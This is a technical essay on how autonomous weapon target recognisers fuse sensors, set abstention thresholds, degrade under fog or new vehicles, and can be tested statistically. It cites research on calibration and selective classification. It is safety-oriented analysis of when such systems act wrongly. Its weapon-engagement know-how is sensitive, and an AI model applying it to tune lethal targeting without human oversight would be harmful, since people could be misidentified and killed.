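Dempster–Shafer theory lets a sensor divide its belief, or mass, among sets of classes as well as single classes. A radar that can't tell a tank from a truck can put mass on "tank or truck", and mass on the set of all classes represents ignorance. An evidential network's vacuity can serve as that last mass. Dempster's rule combines two sensors as follows:

m(A) = Σ m₁(B) × m₂(C) / (1 − κ)

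The sum covers all pairs of sets B and C whose intersection is A. The conflict, κ, is the sum of the mass products over pairs with no class in common. If two sensors each assign 0.9 to "tank" and 0.1 to ignorance, the rule gives "tank" 0.99, so it also double-counts shared errors.

A well-known example by Lotfi Zadeh shows what happens when sensors conflict. Suppose a camera gives "tank" 0.9 and "artillery vehicle" 0.1, while a radar gives "truck" 0.9 and "artillery vehicle" 0.1. The only class both sensors consider possible is "artillery vehicle", so Dempster's rule gives it a mass of 1. *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* compares this with other rules, here with the vehicle names added:

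| Rule | Tank | Truck | Artillery vehicle | Mass on sets of classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0 | 0 | 1 | none |
| Yager | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 on all three |
| Dubois and Prade | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.81 on "tank or truck", 0.09 on each other pair |
| Proportional redistribution | 0.486 | 0.486 | 0.028 | none |

A weapon that acts only when one class reaches 0.9 would act under Dempster's rule and abstain under the other three rules. Multiplying ordinary probabilities gives the same false certainty, so the error comes partly from the zero that each sensor assigns to one of the classes. If 0.01 were moved from each sensor's top class to the class it had assigned zero, the combined value for "artillery vehicle" would be 0.36 instead of 1.

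Discounting has a similar effect. The software moves part of each sensor's mass to ignorance, and with a discount of 10% the mass on "artillery vehicle" falls to 0.13. *An Introduction to the DSm Theory* calls such techniques ad hoc. The right discount also depends on how reliable each sensor is in the current weather, which the designer doesn't know.

It is also unclear what a threshold of 0.9 means for a combined mass. Brodzik and Enders (2011), in *A case of combination of evidence in the Dempster-Shafer theory*, show that when the evidence conflicts, the combined mass can differ from the probability given by the law of total probability, and they conclude that reading masses as probabilities is not appropriate in general. The level of conflict may be more useful to a weapon than the combined mass. In Zadeh's example the conflict is 0.99, and a rule to abstain above some level of conflict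 would catch the error, but it would not catch a mistake that both sensors make.

### Networks that learn to fuse

A network that receives both sensors' data can learn how their errors are related, at least in the conditions it was trained on. Meng, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds*, combine optical satellite images with radar to map land cover. Their network, EDC, subtracts the radar features from the optical ones and uses the difference to decide where to rely more on radar. They measured calibration separately for cloudy and cloud-free pixels:

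| Network | ECE, cloud-free | ECE, cloudy |
|---|---|---|
| EDC | 0.0065 | 0.0053 |
| CloudSeg | 0.0133 | 0.0120 |
| FTransUNet | 0.0163 | 0.0159 |
| CMX | 0.0420 | 0.0419 |

EDC's average accuracy across classes was 71% without cloud and 65% with it, so its confidence must have fallen by a similar amount. Lehmann and colleagues' classifiers, which used only optical images, became badly overconfident under cloud. But Meng and colleagues trained on cloudy images, so cloud was not a new condition for their networks. All four of their networks were about as well calibrated with cloud as without it, which suggests that the training images and the radar matter more for this stability than EDC's design.

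Fusion helps less when a shift affects every input. *Uncertainty Quantification in Data Fusion Classifier for Ship-Wake Detection* (2024) tests networks on 224 simulated radar images of the sea in three frequency bands. The networks were trained on images rotated by multiples of 45° and tested on images rotated by 30°, 60° and 105°. Fusing the bands did not beat the best single band, probably because the rotation changed all three.

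The same study used Monte Carlo dropout to look for unfamiliar images. Averaging the outputs of 100 passes gave slightly worse classification than an ordinary network. Comparing the whole distribution of those outputs with that for validation images improved the score by 12.5% on average. But the method labels every unfamiliar image as a ship wake, which works only because rotating an image of empty sea hardly changes the output.

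Learned fusion can also become more confident when a sensor fails. Ma, Zhang and colleagues found this in existing classifiers and added a training penalty for any rise in confidence when one input is removed (*Calibrating Multimodal Learning*, 2023). This penalty is sensible for redundant sensors but too strict when sensors conflict. If a camera and a radar disagree, the fused confidence should be low, and removing one of them can rightly raise it.

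Recent studies of self-driving cars mostly measure detection accuracy, and their results are mixed. *RAF* (2026) reports that adding a camera to two lidar-radar detectors helped in normal weather but gave little benefit or even did harm in bad weather. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) found that a camera-lidar detector remained robust with a blocked camera as long as the lidar was clean.

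Newer designs try to judge each sensor's reliability before combining them. *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space* (Paek and Kong, 2025) lets a network shift its attention among camera, lidar and radar when one degrades. *SARFusion* (2026) chooses between the camera, the lidar and their combination for each object. *Cocoon* (2024) uses conformal prediction to weight each sensor by how unusual its features are compared with a calibration set. *UP-Fuse* (2026) suppresses input from an unreliable camera, but it still depends on the lidar and leaves lidar failures to future work.

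Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion*, handle damage to part of an image, such as mud on a lens. They train networks on eight simulated camera faults and five lidar faults to predict a variance V for each small area. The software then multiplies the features there by exp(−ηV), where η is learned. With η = 1, an area with V = 2 keeps 14% of its weight. This improved driving in a simulator when the camera, the lidar or both degraded. But if the networks are overconfident about a new kind of fault and V stays low, the damaged features keep nearly their full weight.

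### When a later module can compensate

Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024) argue in *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline* that testing a detector's calibration on its own is not enough, because a well-designed downstream module can tolerate bad confidence scores. They studied software that warns pilots about vehicles on a runway. Its detector finds possible vehicles in camera images, and its tracker uses the sequence of detections to decide whether each vehicle exists.

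The simplest of their confidence-based trackers, called Naive, turns each confidence c into the ratio c/(1 − c) and accumulates the evidence over frames, much like the multiplication above. Two others use the mean and variance of recent confidence scores. The Regression tracker feeds these into a fitted linear model, and the Histogram tracker looks up how common such values were for real and false objects in earlier data. As the detector's calibration error grew, the Naive tracker's failure rate rose more sharply than those of the other two.

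Deglurkar and colleagues express this tolerance as a requirement on the whole system:

Σ P(failure | calibration error l) × P(l) < α

The sum runs over levels of calibration error, and α is the permitted failure rate. Suppose two trackers both fail on 5% of well-calibrated tracks, but the first fails on 60% of badly calibrated tracks and the second on 20%. To keep failures below 10% overall, at most 9% of the first tracker's tracks can be badly calibrated, compared with at most 33% of the second's.

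This argument holds when the later module has data showing what the detector's scores mean in current conditions. The Histogram tracker in effect recalibrates the detector from past examples, so a change in conditions can make its histograms wrong. Deglurkar and colleagues also changed the brightness of the images and measured the share of the tested range over which each system's error rate stayed below a chosen limit:

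| Tracker | Missed objects | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores confidence | 93% | 80% |
| Naive | 22% | 0% |
| Regression | 77% | 56% |
| Histogram | 82% | 17% |

The tracker that ignored confidence and only counted detections was the most robust on both measures, but it located objects less accurately. The percentages are rough because the test used only eleven brightness levels. They still show that a tracker that tolerates a badly calibrated detector in familiar conditions won't necessarily tolerate new conditions.

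A tracker can correct for wrong confidence only if the errors also affect how the scores vary over time. If the confidence for a false object flickers between 0.3 and 0.9, a tracker can learn to give it less weight. But an unfamiliar truck that scores 0.95 for "tank" in every frame has the same high mean and low variance as a real tank, so a tracker that uses only those scores can't tell them apart. Adding a second sensor could distinguish them if it doesn't make the same mistake.

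## What happens to a fixed abstention threshold in new conditions

The weapon compares its confidence with an abstention threshold, whether that confidence comes from one network, an ensemble or several fused sensors. The designer usually chose the threshold from test results. New conditions change how often the weapon acts and how often it is wrong when it does, and one rate can improve while the other gets much worse.

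### One threshold in clear air and in fog

Both figures depend only on the accuracy a, the share s of right answers that pass the threshold, and the share w of wrong answers that pass it.

coverage = a × s + (1 − a) × w

selective risk = (1 − a) × w / coverage

Suppose a network classifies 1,000 vehicles in clear air, 900 of them correctly. If 80% of the correct answers and 10% of the incorrect ones pass the abstention threshold, the weapon acts on 730 vehicles, 10 of which are misclassified. Coverage is therefore 73% and selective risk is 1.4%.

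In fog the network gets 600 of 1,000 vehicles right, and 60% of those answers pass the threshold. Of the 400 wrong answers, 40% pass. The weapon now acts on 520 vehicles and is wrong about 160, so coverage is 52% and selective risk is 31%. It makes 16 times as many mistakes as before, even though it abstains almost twice as often, which could look like the safeguard working.

The odds of a mistake show where the increase comes from:

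risk / (1 − risk) = ((1 − a) / a) × (w / s)

The odds that an answer passing the threshold is wrong rise from 1/72 in clear air to 4/9 in fog, a factor of 32. Lower accuracy multiplies the odds by 6, and the threshold's weaker separation of right from wrong answers multiplies them by another 5.3. In fog, 360 right answers and 160 wrong ones pass. To keep the clear-air risk with the same 360 right answers, the threshold could let through only 5 wrong ones.

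Other combinations are possible:

| Conditions | Right answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 720 of 900 | 10 of 100 | 73% | 1.4% |
| Fog | 360 of 600 | 160 of 400 | 52% | 31% |
| Fog, with the clear-air values of s and w | 480 of 600 | 40 of 400 | 52% | 7.7% |
| Coverage collapses | 60 of 600 | 4 of 400 | 6.4% | 6.3% |
| Coverage stays put | 510 of 600 | 220 of 400 | 73% | 30% |

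The last row could describe new variants of known vehicles, which lower confidence less than visible damage to the image does. A unit can count how often its weapon abstains, but it needs to know what the vehicles were to measure the selective risk. The two fog rows have the same abstention count, but their selective risks differ by a factor of four.

### The guarantee and the step that fails

The guarantee of Geifman and El-Yaniv comes from a search for the lowest threshold that keeps selective risk below a target:

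1. Sort m labelled images by confidence and try the threshold in the middle of the list.
2. Count the answers that pass, n, and the wrong ones among them, e.
3. Calculate b, an upper limit on the true error rate, from n and e.
4. If b is below the target, try a lower threshold to gain coverage. Otherwise try a higher one.
5. Repeat, halving the remaining list each time, for k = log₂ m steps, rounded up.

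The limit b solves

Σⱼ₌₀ᵉ C(n, j) × bʲ × (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ/k

The left side is the probability of at most e mistakes in n answers if the true error rate were b. C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j answers out of n, and δ is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails. Dividing δ by k accounts for trying k thresholds.

If the clear-air figures above came from 1,000 labelled images, the search would take ten steps. With δ = 0.001, 730 answers and 10 mistakes, b is about 3.8%. The designer could then state with 99.9% confidence that the weapon's selective risk in clear air is below 3.8%, but its selective risk in fog is 31%.

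The formula treats every answer that passes the threshold as an independent draw with the same chance of being wrong. The proof justifies this by assuming that the labelled images and the later ones come from the same distribution and face the same threshold. If the later images come from fog, the threshold lets through a different population of answers with a different error rate. The calculation doesn't use the new images, so b stays at 3.8% however thick the fog gets. Collecting more clear-air images would bring b closer to 1.4% and make the guarantee look more precise, but it would not make the guarantee more reliable in fog.

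### The gap to an ideal selector

Even a network with poor accuracy could be safe if the system abstained on exactly the right images. Rabanser and Papernot measure how far a real system falls short of that. For a network with accuracy a, an ideal selector answers all the images the network gets right before any that it gets wrong. At coverage c, the accuracy of its answers is

1 if c ≤ a, and a/c if c > a

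The selective classification gap is the accuracy an ideal selector would achieve at the same coverage minus the actual accuracy of the answers. In the fog example, the model's predictions are right for 60% of all inputs, so an ideal selector would make no mistakes at 52% coverage. The gap is 31 percentage points, compared with 1.4 in clear air.

Rabanser and Papernot bound the gap by the sum of five terms:

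- **Ambiguity.** Some images don't determine the class, like the grey blobs that could be tanks or trucks.
- **Limits of the model.** The network is too simple to learn the best possible rule.
- **Ranking.** The confidence puts some wrong answers above right ones.
- **Small samples.** Estimates from n test images have an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.
- **Training and shift.** Training stops short of the best weights, or the images in use differ from those in training.

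The breakdown is more useful as a checklist than as an exact sum. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that its terms interact, since a larger network often ranks better too. With two classes, their formula for the second term can also assign the largest possible error to a perfect answer. It compares the probability that the answer is right with the probability that the vehicle is military. If the vehicle is certainly civilian and the network calls it civilian, these probabilities are 1 and 0, the furthest apart they can be.

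Monotone recalibration barely narrows the gap because it keeps the answers in the same order, which leaves the ranking term unchanged. Some corrections, such as histogram binning, make the ranking worse. Histogram binning gives every image in a range of confidences the same value, so a threshold can no longer separate the better answers in that range from the worse ones.

To test whether the confidence ranking can be improved, a developer can train a second model to predict the network's mistakes. If the second model identifies mistakes better than the network's confidence does, the confidence omits usable information. In Rabanser and Papernot's experiments, only ensembles and a method that relabels uncertain images during training reliably predicted their own errors.

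Rabanser and Papernot then tested selection under shift on CIFAR-10-C, a collection of distorted CIFAR-10 images, and on tissue slides in which a network looks for tumours. The test slides came from a different hospital than the training slides. The gap widened with stronger distortions and with the change of hospital. They conclude that abstention no longer isolates the easy images and that the classifiers become confidently wrong.

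The gap can widen even when confidence separates right from wrong answers as well as before. In the third row of the table above, s and w keep their clear-air values, but the gap grows from 1.4 to 7.7 points only because there are more wrong answers. The weapon is more dangerous either way, but a better score can only reduce the part of the gap that comes from poor separation.

### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs together

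A weapon usually operates in a mix of conditions, such as fog and clear air. Kamath, Jia and Liang studied a similar mix in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020), using a language model that finds answers in a text passage. They trained it on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and tested it on equal numbers of SQuAD questions and questions from one of five other datasets. Its accuracy was 81% on SQuAD and between 18% and 48% on the others.

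At a confidence of 0.6, about 80% of the answers were right on SQuAD but only 45% on the other datasets. No single threshold suits both, because one strict enough for the unfamiliar questions rejects many correct answers to familiar ones.

Kamath and colleagues therefore trained a second model to predict whether an answer was right. It used the five highest probabilities, the length of the answer and the length of the passage. Its training examples came from SQuAD and from one of the other datasets, but never from the one used for testing. The table shows how many questions each system could answer at a given accuracy.

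| Basis for abstaining | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 48% | 21% |
| Error predictor, trained on SQuAD only | 54% | 27% |
| Error predictor, trained on SQuAD and another dataset | 56% | 29% |
| Ideal ranking | 75% | 67% |

Exposure to one kind of shift thus helped with a different kind, most of all when the two datasets were similar. Without passage length as an input, coverage at 80% accuracy fell from 56% to 52%. Length differs between the datasets, so it probably helps indicate which kind of question the model is facing. A target recogniser could use range, time of day or a visibility reading in the same way. When all the questions came from one source, the error predictor had almost no advantage over softmax confidence.

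These figures are optimistic for a weapon, because Kamath and colleagues used the correct answers to the test questions to set each threshold at the point where accuracy reached 80% or 90%. A designer who has to fix the threshold beforehand doesn't have those answers.

Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, extend the definitions to this situation. They calculate coverage and selective risk over everything the system meets in use, including familiar images, changed images of known classes and objects of unknown classes. They argue that a detector of unfamiliar images is the wrong tool for deciding when to abstain. In the example above, a perfect fog detector would make the weapon abstain on all 1,000 foggy vehicles, including the 600 it gets right. In clear air the weapon would never abstain, so the selective risk would be 10% instead of 1.4%.

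### A frozen threshold on new medical scans

The closest thing to a field test comes from medicine. Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, trained an ensemble of five networks on 5,000 ultrasound images of thyroid lumps. The system refers an image to a radiologist if the networks disagree too much. Otherwise, it recommends a biopsy when the probability of cancer is high, suggests no biopsy when it is low, and refers everything in between. These three outcomes resemble those of a weapon that engages a target, passes it by or asks the operator.

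Sadib and colleagues chose thresholds so that at least 95% of the biopsy recommendations would be for cancers. They then applied the networks, calibration and thresholds, unchanged, to 614 images from another dataset. They tried several disagreement thresholds, each named after the share of development images that passed it. In the table, an answer is wrong if the system recommended a biopsy for a benign lump or no biopsy for a cancer.

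| Setting and dataset | Images answered | Wrong answers among these |
|---|---|---|
| 80% setting, original dataset | 69% | 4.7% |
| 80% setting, new dataset | 37% | 37% |
| 50% setting, new dataset | 16% | 22% |

As in the fog example, coverage was lower and risk far higher at the 80% setting, where 62% of biopsy recommendations were for cancers. The stricter 50% setting referred 84% of the new images to a radiologist, and still only 77% of its biopsy recommendations were for cancers.

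Part of this fall comes from prior shift, since cancers made up 71% of the original images and 38% of the new ones. By Bayes' rule, that change alone would lower the 95% to about 83%. The rest of the fall to 62% must come from other differences, such as in the scans and in how the two datasets crop the lump. A target recogniser could face a similar change in cropping if a new detector draws its boxes differently.

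The thresholds were also unstable before any shift. When Sadib and colleagues repeated the procedure on five splits of the original data, each time using 400 images to choose thresholds, the probability required for a biopsy recommendation ranged from 0.55 to 0.92. They conclude that each site needs its own recalibration and threshold validation.

### A drop in coverage as an alarm

The new scans did give a warning that required no labels. The 50% setting should have let half the images past the disagreement check, and only 20.5% got through. Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, turn this kind of warning into an automatic test:

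1. Choose ten thresholds that give coverages spread between 10% and just under 100% on familiar images.
2. For each threshold j, calculate a lower limit bⱼ that the coverage on familiar images should exceed with high probability.
3. Collect a window of recent images and measure the coverage cⱼ at each threshold.
4. Calculate the average shortfall, V = (1/10) × Σⱼ max(0, bⱼ − cⱼ).
5. Raise an alarm if V is significantly above zero.

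In the fog example, a window of 50 vehicles would contain about 36 answers above the threshold in clear air and 26 in fog, so the change would probably be detectable. Using three networks trained on ImageNet, Bar-Shalom and colleagues distinguished shifted from ordinary windows of 50 images with an AUROC above 0.9. The shifts included noise, rotation, manipulated images and photographs of unknown classes. Checking only one threshold can miss a shift. In one test with unknown classes, coverage was normal at the 90% setting, and the largest shortfall appeared near 40%.

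The test can run on a small platform because it stores only ten thresholds and ten limits, but it has several limitations. V counts only shortfalls, so it misses shifts that raise confidence, which a designed input or a badly adapted network might cause. Another test compares the full distribution of softmax outputs in both directions, but with a ResNet-50 it needed windows of 200 images to do about as well as the coverage test did with 50. A weapon that meets one vehicle an hour would need about two days to fill even the 50-image window. An alarm also doesn't measure the danger, since the two fog rows in the first table have the same coverage. The safe response to an alarm is probably to refer every case to the operator until someone has checked a sample of answers.

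### Scores that separate right from wrong answers better

A different score could accept fewer wrong answers at the same coverage. Liang and colleagues propose the logit margin, the highest logit minus the second highest. Temperature scaling can change how images rank by softmax confidence, but not how they rank by margin, because it divides every margin by the same number. A fixed margin threshold is still sensitive to the scale of the logits. If a new camera halves all the logits, the margins also halve, and fewer answers pass.

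Distance in feature space is another candidate, and researchers have suggested it for cloudy satellite images, where confidence had become a poor guide to abstaining. The usual version measures how far an image is from the training images. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, argue that this is the wrong comparison. By a classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best possible score is the ratio

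(density of x among images the network gets right) / (density of x among images it gets wrong)

The approximation compares two distances. Let u be the distance from the new image to its nearest neighbours among correctly classified training images, and v the distance to its nearest neighbours among misclassified ones. The score is ln(v/u), which is high when the image is closer to the correctly classified images than to the misclassified ones.

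The table gives their results on ImageNet and variants of it, such as sketches and distorted photographs. The measure averages over all thresholds and is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one. CLIP is the image-and-text model described earlier, and EVA is a large network trained on ImageNet's labels.

| Score | CLIP, seven test sets | EVA, four test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.387 | 0.264 |
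| Distance to training images | 0.474 | 0.282 |
| Logit margin | 0.200 | 0.172 |
| Relative distance, ln(v/u) | 0.225 | 0.188 |
| Relative distance and margin combined | 0.163 | 0.166 |

Plain distance did worse than softmax confidence. The margin, which takes one subtraction to compute, gave most of the improvement. The advantage depends on the task. On product reviews from new customers, the best combination scored 0.387 and softmax scored 0.401.

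Relative distance has two weaknesses when used in a weapon. It needs misclassified training images, and a radar network that classifies all its training images correctly has none. It also ignores how far away an image is overall. An image with u = 2 and v = 4 gets the same score as one with u = 20 and v = 40, although the second is much less familiar. Heng and Soh report good results on unknown classes, but they did not set a threshold on familiar images and then apply it to new ones. Their results therefore show better ranking, but not whether a fixed threshold would remain valid.

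### A threshold for each condition

If fog needs a stricter threshold than clear air, a designer can set one for each and switch between them. This works only for conditions that the designer foresaw and that the weapon can recognise. It also multiplies the number of labelled images needed. For an error limit of 5% with 90% confidence, each threshold needs at least 45 labelled answers, and more if any of them is wrong. Four kinds of weather and three kinds of terrain make twelve conditions, which together need at least 540 answers.

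The stricter threshold may also leave little coverage. In fog, raising the threshold removes right answers as well as wrong ones, and if the most confident answers include many mistakes, no threshold will meet the target. The acceptable selective risk depends on the consequences of a wrong engagement and of a missed one, and it has to be set in the rule for the whole weapon.

### Learned gates

A network can also learn when to abstain during training. It is given an extra output, called a learned gate, which is trained to be high on images the network will answer well, subject to a target for how many it should answer. Rubi and Katz (2026), in *Selective Prediction Intervals*, built a learned gate for networks that predict a number and a range that should contain the true value. A weapon might use such a network to estimate a target's distance.

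Rubi and Katz found that abstaining when the range is wide discards the wrong cases, because wide ranges contain the true value more often than narrow ones. Across 18 datasets, width detected ranges that miss the true value with an AUROC of 0.38, which is worse than chance. Their gate, trained together with the network, reached 0.79, and disagreement within an ensemble reached about 0.59. On a score that penalises both wide ranges and misses, the gate closed a median of 87% of the gap between the width rule and a perfect selector. A gate added to a finished network did worse than the jointly trained one on 15 of the 18 datasets.

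The evidence on shift is much thinner. For each dataset, Rubi and Katz picked the input variable that best tracked the errors and treated the fifth of cases with the highest values as shifted, rather than collecting data from new conditions. The gate's abstention rate was a median of 19 percentage points higher in those cases, compared with 5 for the width rule. But the gate had seen similar cases in training, and the researchers used the errors to choose the shifted cases. It would have neither advantage in fog or a new tank. Rubi and Katz also give no guarantee on the answers the gate accepts. SelectiveNet, the learned gate in the experiment with handwritten letters, gave little protection against copied mistakes.

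## What calibration error can and cannot show in operational testing

Operational testing means trying a weapon in conditions like those in which soldiers will use it. For a weapon with an abstention threshold, the tests should show how often answers with confidence above the threshold are wrong in each kind of weather and terrain. Calibration studies usually report expected calibration error (ECE) instead. A high ECE in a large test is good evidence that a network's confidence is wrong, but a network with a low ECE can still be dangerous.

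### Bins and small samples

ECE depends on where the tester puts the edges of the confidence bins. The ten invented answers used earlier to introduce ECE gave 0.16 with two bins, but they give 0.12 with one bin and 0.30 with a separate bin for each confidence value. Overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin partly cancel, so splitting a bin can raise ECE but never lower it.

Narrow bins have the opposite fault. Suppose a perfectly calibrated network gives n answers with confidence p. The share of right answers will still differ from p by chance, on average by about

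0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

ECE ignores whether a bin's accuracy is above or below its average confidence, so chance differences between the two do not cancel out across bins. With ten bins covering confidences from 0.5 to 1, a perfectly calibrated network whose confidences are spread evenly over that range will have an ECE of about 0.10 on 100 test images, 0.03 on 1,000 and 0.01 on 10,000. A tester with 10,000 images in clear air and 100 in fog would probably find a higher ECE in fog even if fog made no difference.

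A tester can estimate how much of an ECE is due to chance by simulating a calibrated network. The tester keeps the real confidences, randomly marks each answer right with a probability equal to its confidence, and recalculates the ECE. Repeating this a thousand times shows whether the real ECE is higher than chance would explain.

The choice of bins affects the ECE much less when a network is overconfident at every confidence level. All the gaps then have the same sign, so the ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy wherever the bin edges are. This is probably why Argüello Ron and colleagues found that the ECE of their badly overconfident terrain classifier hardly changed between 5 and 30 bins.

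Smooth calibration error is a newer measure that needs no bins. It is the largest possible value of

average of w(c) × (r − c)

where c is the confidence of an answer and r is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The weight w(c) can be any function with values between −1 and 1 and a slope no steeper than 1. Because the weight can't jump, a tiny change in confidence can't change the result much.

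This smoothness has a drawback for a weapon. Suppose 500 answers have confidence 0.899 and are all correct, while another 500 have confidence 0.901 and are correct 80% of the time. The smooth calibration error is only about 0.0001, because it gives the two groups almost the same weight and their errors nearly cancel. The ECE is zero with one bin and 0.10 with a bin edge at 0.9. A weapon with a threshold of 0.9 acts only on the second group, so it is wrong 20% of the time when it acts. Because the weapon treats answers on either side of the threshold differently, a tester should always put a bin edge there.

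### Averages that hide dangerous answers

Calibration errors in different conditions can cancel within a bin, as they did for the temperature fitted on mixed weather. If a network reports 0.8 confidence for each of 100 vehicles in forest and 100 in desert, and gets 70 right in forest and 90 in desert, its overall ECE is zero. Calculating the ECE separately for each terrain reveals both errors, but each estimate then uses half the data and is noisier.

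ECE also weights each bin by its number of answers, while a weapon acts only on answers above its threshold. Suppose a recogniser classifies 10,000 vehicles and is perfectly calibrated on the 9,800 that fall below a threshold of 0.95. The other 200 answers have an average confidence of 0.97, but only 154 of them are right. The ECE is 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.004, which is excellent by the standards of most studies, but the weapon would misidentify the target in 23% of its engagements.

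A network that reports the overall class frequencies for every image can have a better ECE than a much more useful network. With equal numbers of military and civilian vehicles, the first network has an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.25, while a network that is right 95% of the time with a confidence of 0.99 has an ECE of 0.04 and a Brier score of 0.05.

Expected calibration error (ECE) leaves out everything the network did not label, so a robot's ECE could improve while the network labelled far less of each scene.

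### A test of ten scene classifiers

In a Los Alamos National Laboratory study, *Post-hoc Uncertainty Quantification for DL*, Skurikhin, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) tested ten network designs on satellite and aerial images of 45 kinds of scene, including power stations, harbours and airplanes. They treated each network as a black box, using only its outputs, so a government tester could evaluate a contractor's network the same way.

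The test had three parts:

1. They measured accuracy, ECE and Brier score on 6,300 test images, 140 from each category.
2. They made ten altered copies of the whole test set by changing brightness, contrast and rotation. They kept the contrast and rotation changes small, but let brightness vary beyond the original range to imitate different sunlight and viewing angles.
3. They repeated the measurements on each copy and reported the average and the spread.

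The networks ranked differently on the altered copies than on the original images. ResNet-50 did nearly as well as the two transformer networks on the originals but worse than them on the altered copies. ConvNeXt ranked below ResNet-50 on the originals but did about as well as the transformers on the altered copies. Networks pretrained on ordinary photographs were more accurate and better calibrated than those trained from scratch, and their results usually varied less between copies.

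The ECE did not differ significantly between 10 and 30 bins. Chance differences are small in a test of this size, so the result doesn't mean that the number of bins is unimportant in a test of 100 images. Skurikhin and colleagues call the choice of bins an open problem.

The test would not be enough to approve a weapon. A network that classified all 140 images of one category correctly would show, with 95% confidence, only that its error rate on that category is below 2.1%. The ten altered copies don't lower that limit, because they show the same 140 places. Performance at new sites could vary much more than the spread between copies, which measures sensitivity to brightness and rotation. Every category also had the same number of images, which Skurikhin and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

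### How many trials a low error rate requires

Suppose at most 1% of the answers above the threshold may be wrong. If the true error rate were exactly 1%, the probability of n right answers in a row would be 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 299, so 299 independent answers without a mistake show with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 1%. A test that allows one mistake needs 473 answers, and one that allows two needs 628.

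Five types of weather, four terrains and three sensor settings make 60 combinations, or cells. Testing each cell separately takes 60 × 299 = 17,940 error-free answers. Only answers above the threshold count, so if the weapon gives one for 52% of vehicles, as in the earlier fog example, testers need 34,500 vehicle sightings.

Even this test would often fail a weapon that meets the requirement. A weapon with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing one cell without an error. At 0.1%, the chance is 74% for one cell but practically zero for all 60. Allowing a few errors would make the test less likely to fail a good weapon, but would also make it longer.

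A bad weapon can also pass some cells by chance. If its true error rate were 1% in every cell, it would pass about three of the 60. To be 95% confident about all the cells at once, testers could divide the permitted 5% chance of a false pass equally among the cells. Each cell would then need 706 error-free answers, or 42,360 in total. Hardly any test programme could stage that many live encounters.

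### Frames from one flight

A camera running at 30 frames per second records about 300 frames of a tank in ten seconds, but these amount to far fewer than 300 independent trials because successive frames add little new information. A network that mistakes the tank for a truck in the first frame may repeat the mistake in every later frame.

If each flight contributes m frames, a common estimate of the equivalent number of independent frames is

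n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of frames, and ρ is the correlation between the errors on two frames from the same flight. Suppose 30 flights produce 100 frames each and ρ is 0.3. The 3,000 frames are equivalent to about 98 independent ones. Recording more frames per flight would hardly help, since n_eff can't exceed 30/0.3 = 100. To reach 299 independent frames, the testers would need 92 flights of 100 frames each.

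Even a weak correlation within groups matters when each group is large. Argüello Ron and colleagues tested their terrain classifier on 19,471 patches from 124 images, about 157 per image. Resampling whole images instead of patches made the interval for the change in ECE about three times as wide. By the formula above, this corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.05, but that is enough to make the 19,471 patches equivalent to roughly 2,300 independent ones.

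Testers can't estimate the error correlation ρ from a test with no mistakes, because there are no errors to correlate. The cautious choice is to count each flight as one trial and to vary the vehicles, routes and days as much as possible, since even separate flights are not fully independent if they pass over the same parked tank on the same morning.

### Pooling results across conditions

Testers can reduce the number of trials by pooling the cells. With five trials in each of the 60 cells, 300 error-free answers would meet the 1% requirement for the average error rate. If the weapon is wrong 30% of the time in one cell and never in the other 59, its average error rate is only 0.5%, but a unit that spends the winter in that one cell's conditions would experience the 30% rate. Five trials in that cell would reveal no mistake 17% of the time.

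As a compromise, testers can fit a statistical model that estimates one baseline and the effect of each weather type, terrain and sensor setting. This takes ten numbers instead of 60 separate error rates. Suppose the odds of an error are 1 to 199 in clear desert, fog multiplies them by 4, and forest multiplies them by 3. The model then predicts odds of 12 to 199 for fog in forest, an error rate of 5.7%, even if the testers flew few missions there.

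This assumes that fog has the same effect on the odds in forest as in desert. If trees hide half the vehicle and fog hides the rest, the true error rate could be 40%. Testers can add a term for the combination, but estimating that term takes more trials in foggy forest, which pooling was meant to avoid.

In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the US standards agency NIST recommends models of this family, generalised linear mixed models, for testing language models. They can give each test question its own difficulty and estimate how much of the variation in the results comes from each source. For a weapon, the same method could give each flight its own difficulty, so that a hundred easy frames from one flight would not count as a hundred separate successes. The publication doesn't deal with weapons or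 image classifiers, but it addresses two mistakes that weapon testers can also make, which the trade publication ExecutiveGov, in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, describes as conflating different measures of performance and failing to quantify uncertainty.

### What to report beside ECE

Argüello Ron and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy, calibration, the share of the scene that a model labels, and the behaviour of its conformal sets together. For a weapon that abstains, a useful report would contain at least these figures:

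| Figure | What ECE alone would miss |
|---|---|
| Brier score or log loss | Confidence that is right on average but doesn't distinguish one image from another |
| Average confidence minus accuracy, by condition | Errors that cancel between forest and desert |
| Error rate above the threshold, with an upper limit | Mistakes on the few answers that lead to action |
| Selective risk at every level of coverage | Whether a stricter threshold would help |
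| Coverage, with missed vehicles counted | Good scores based on a few easy vehicles |
| Intervals from resampling whole flights | Differences due to the choice of flights |

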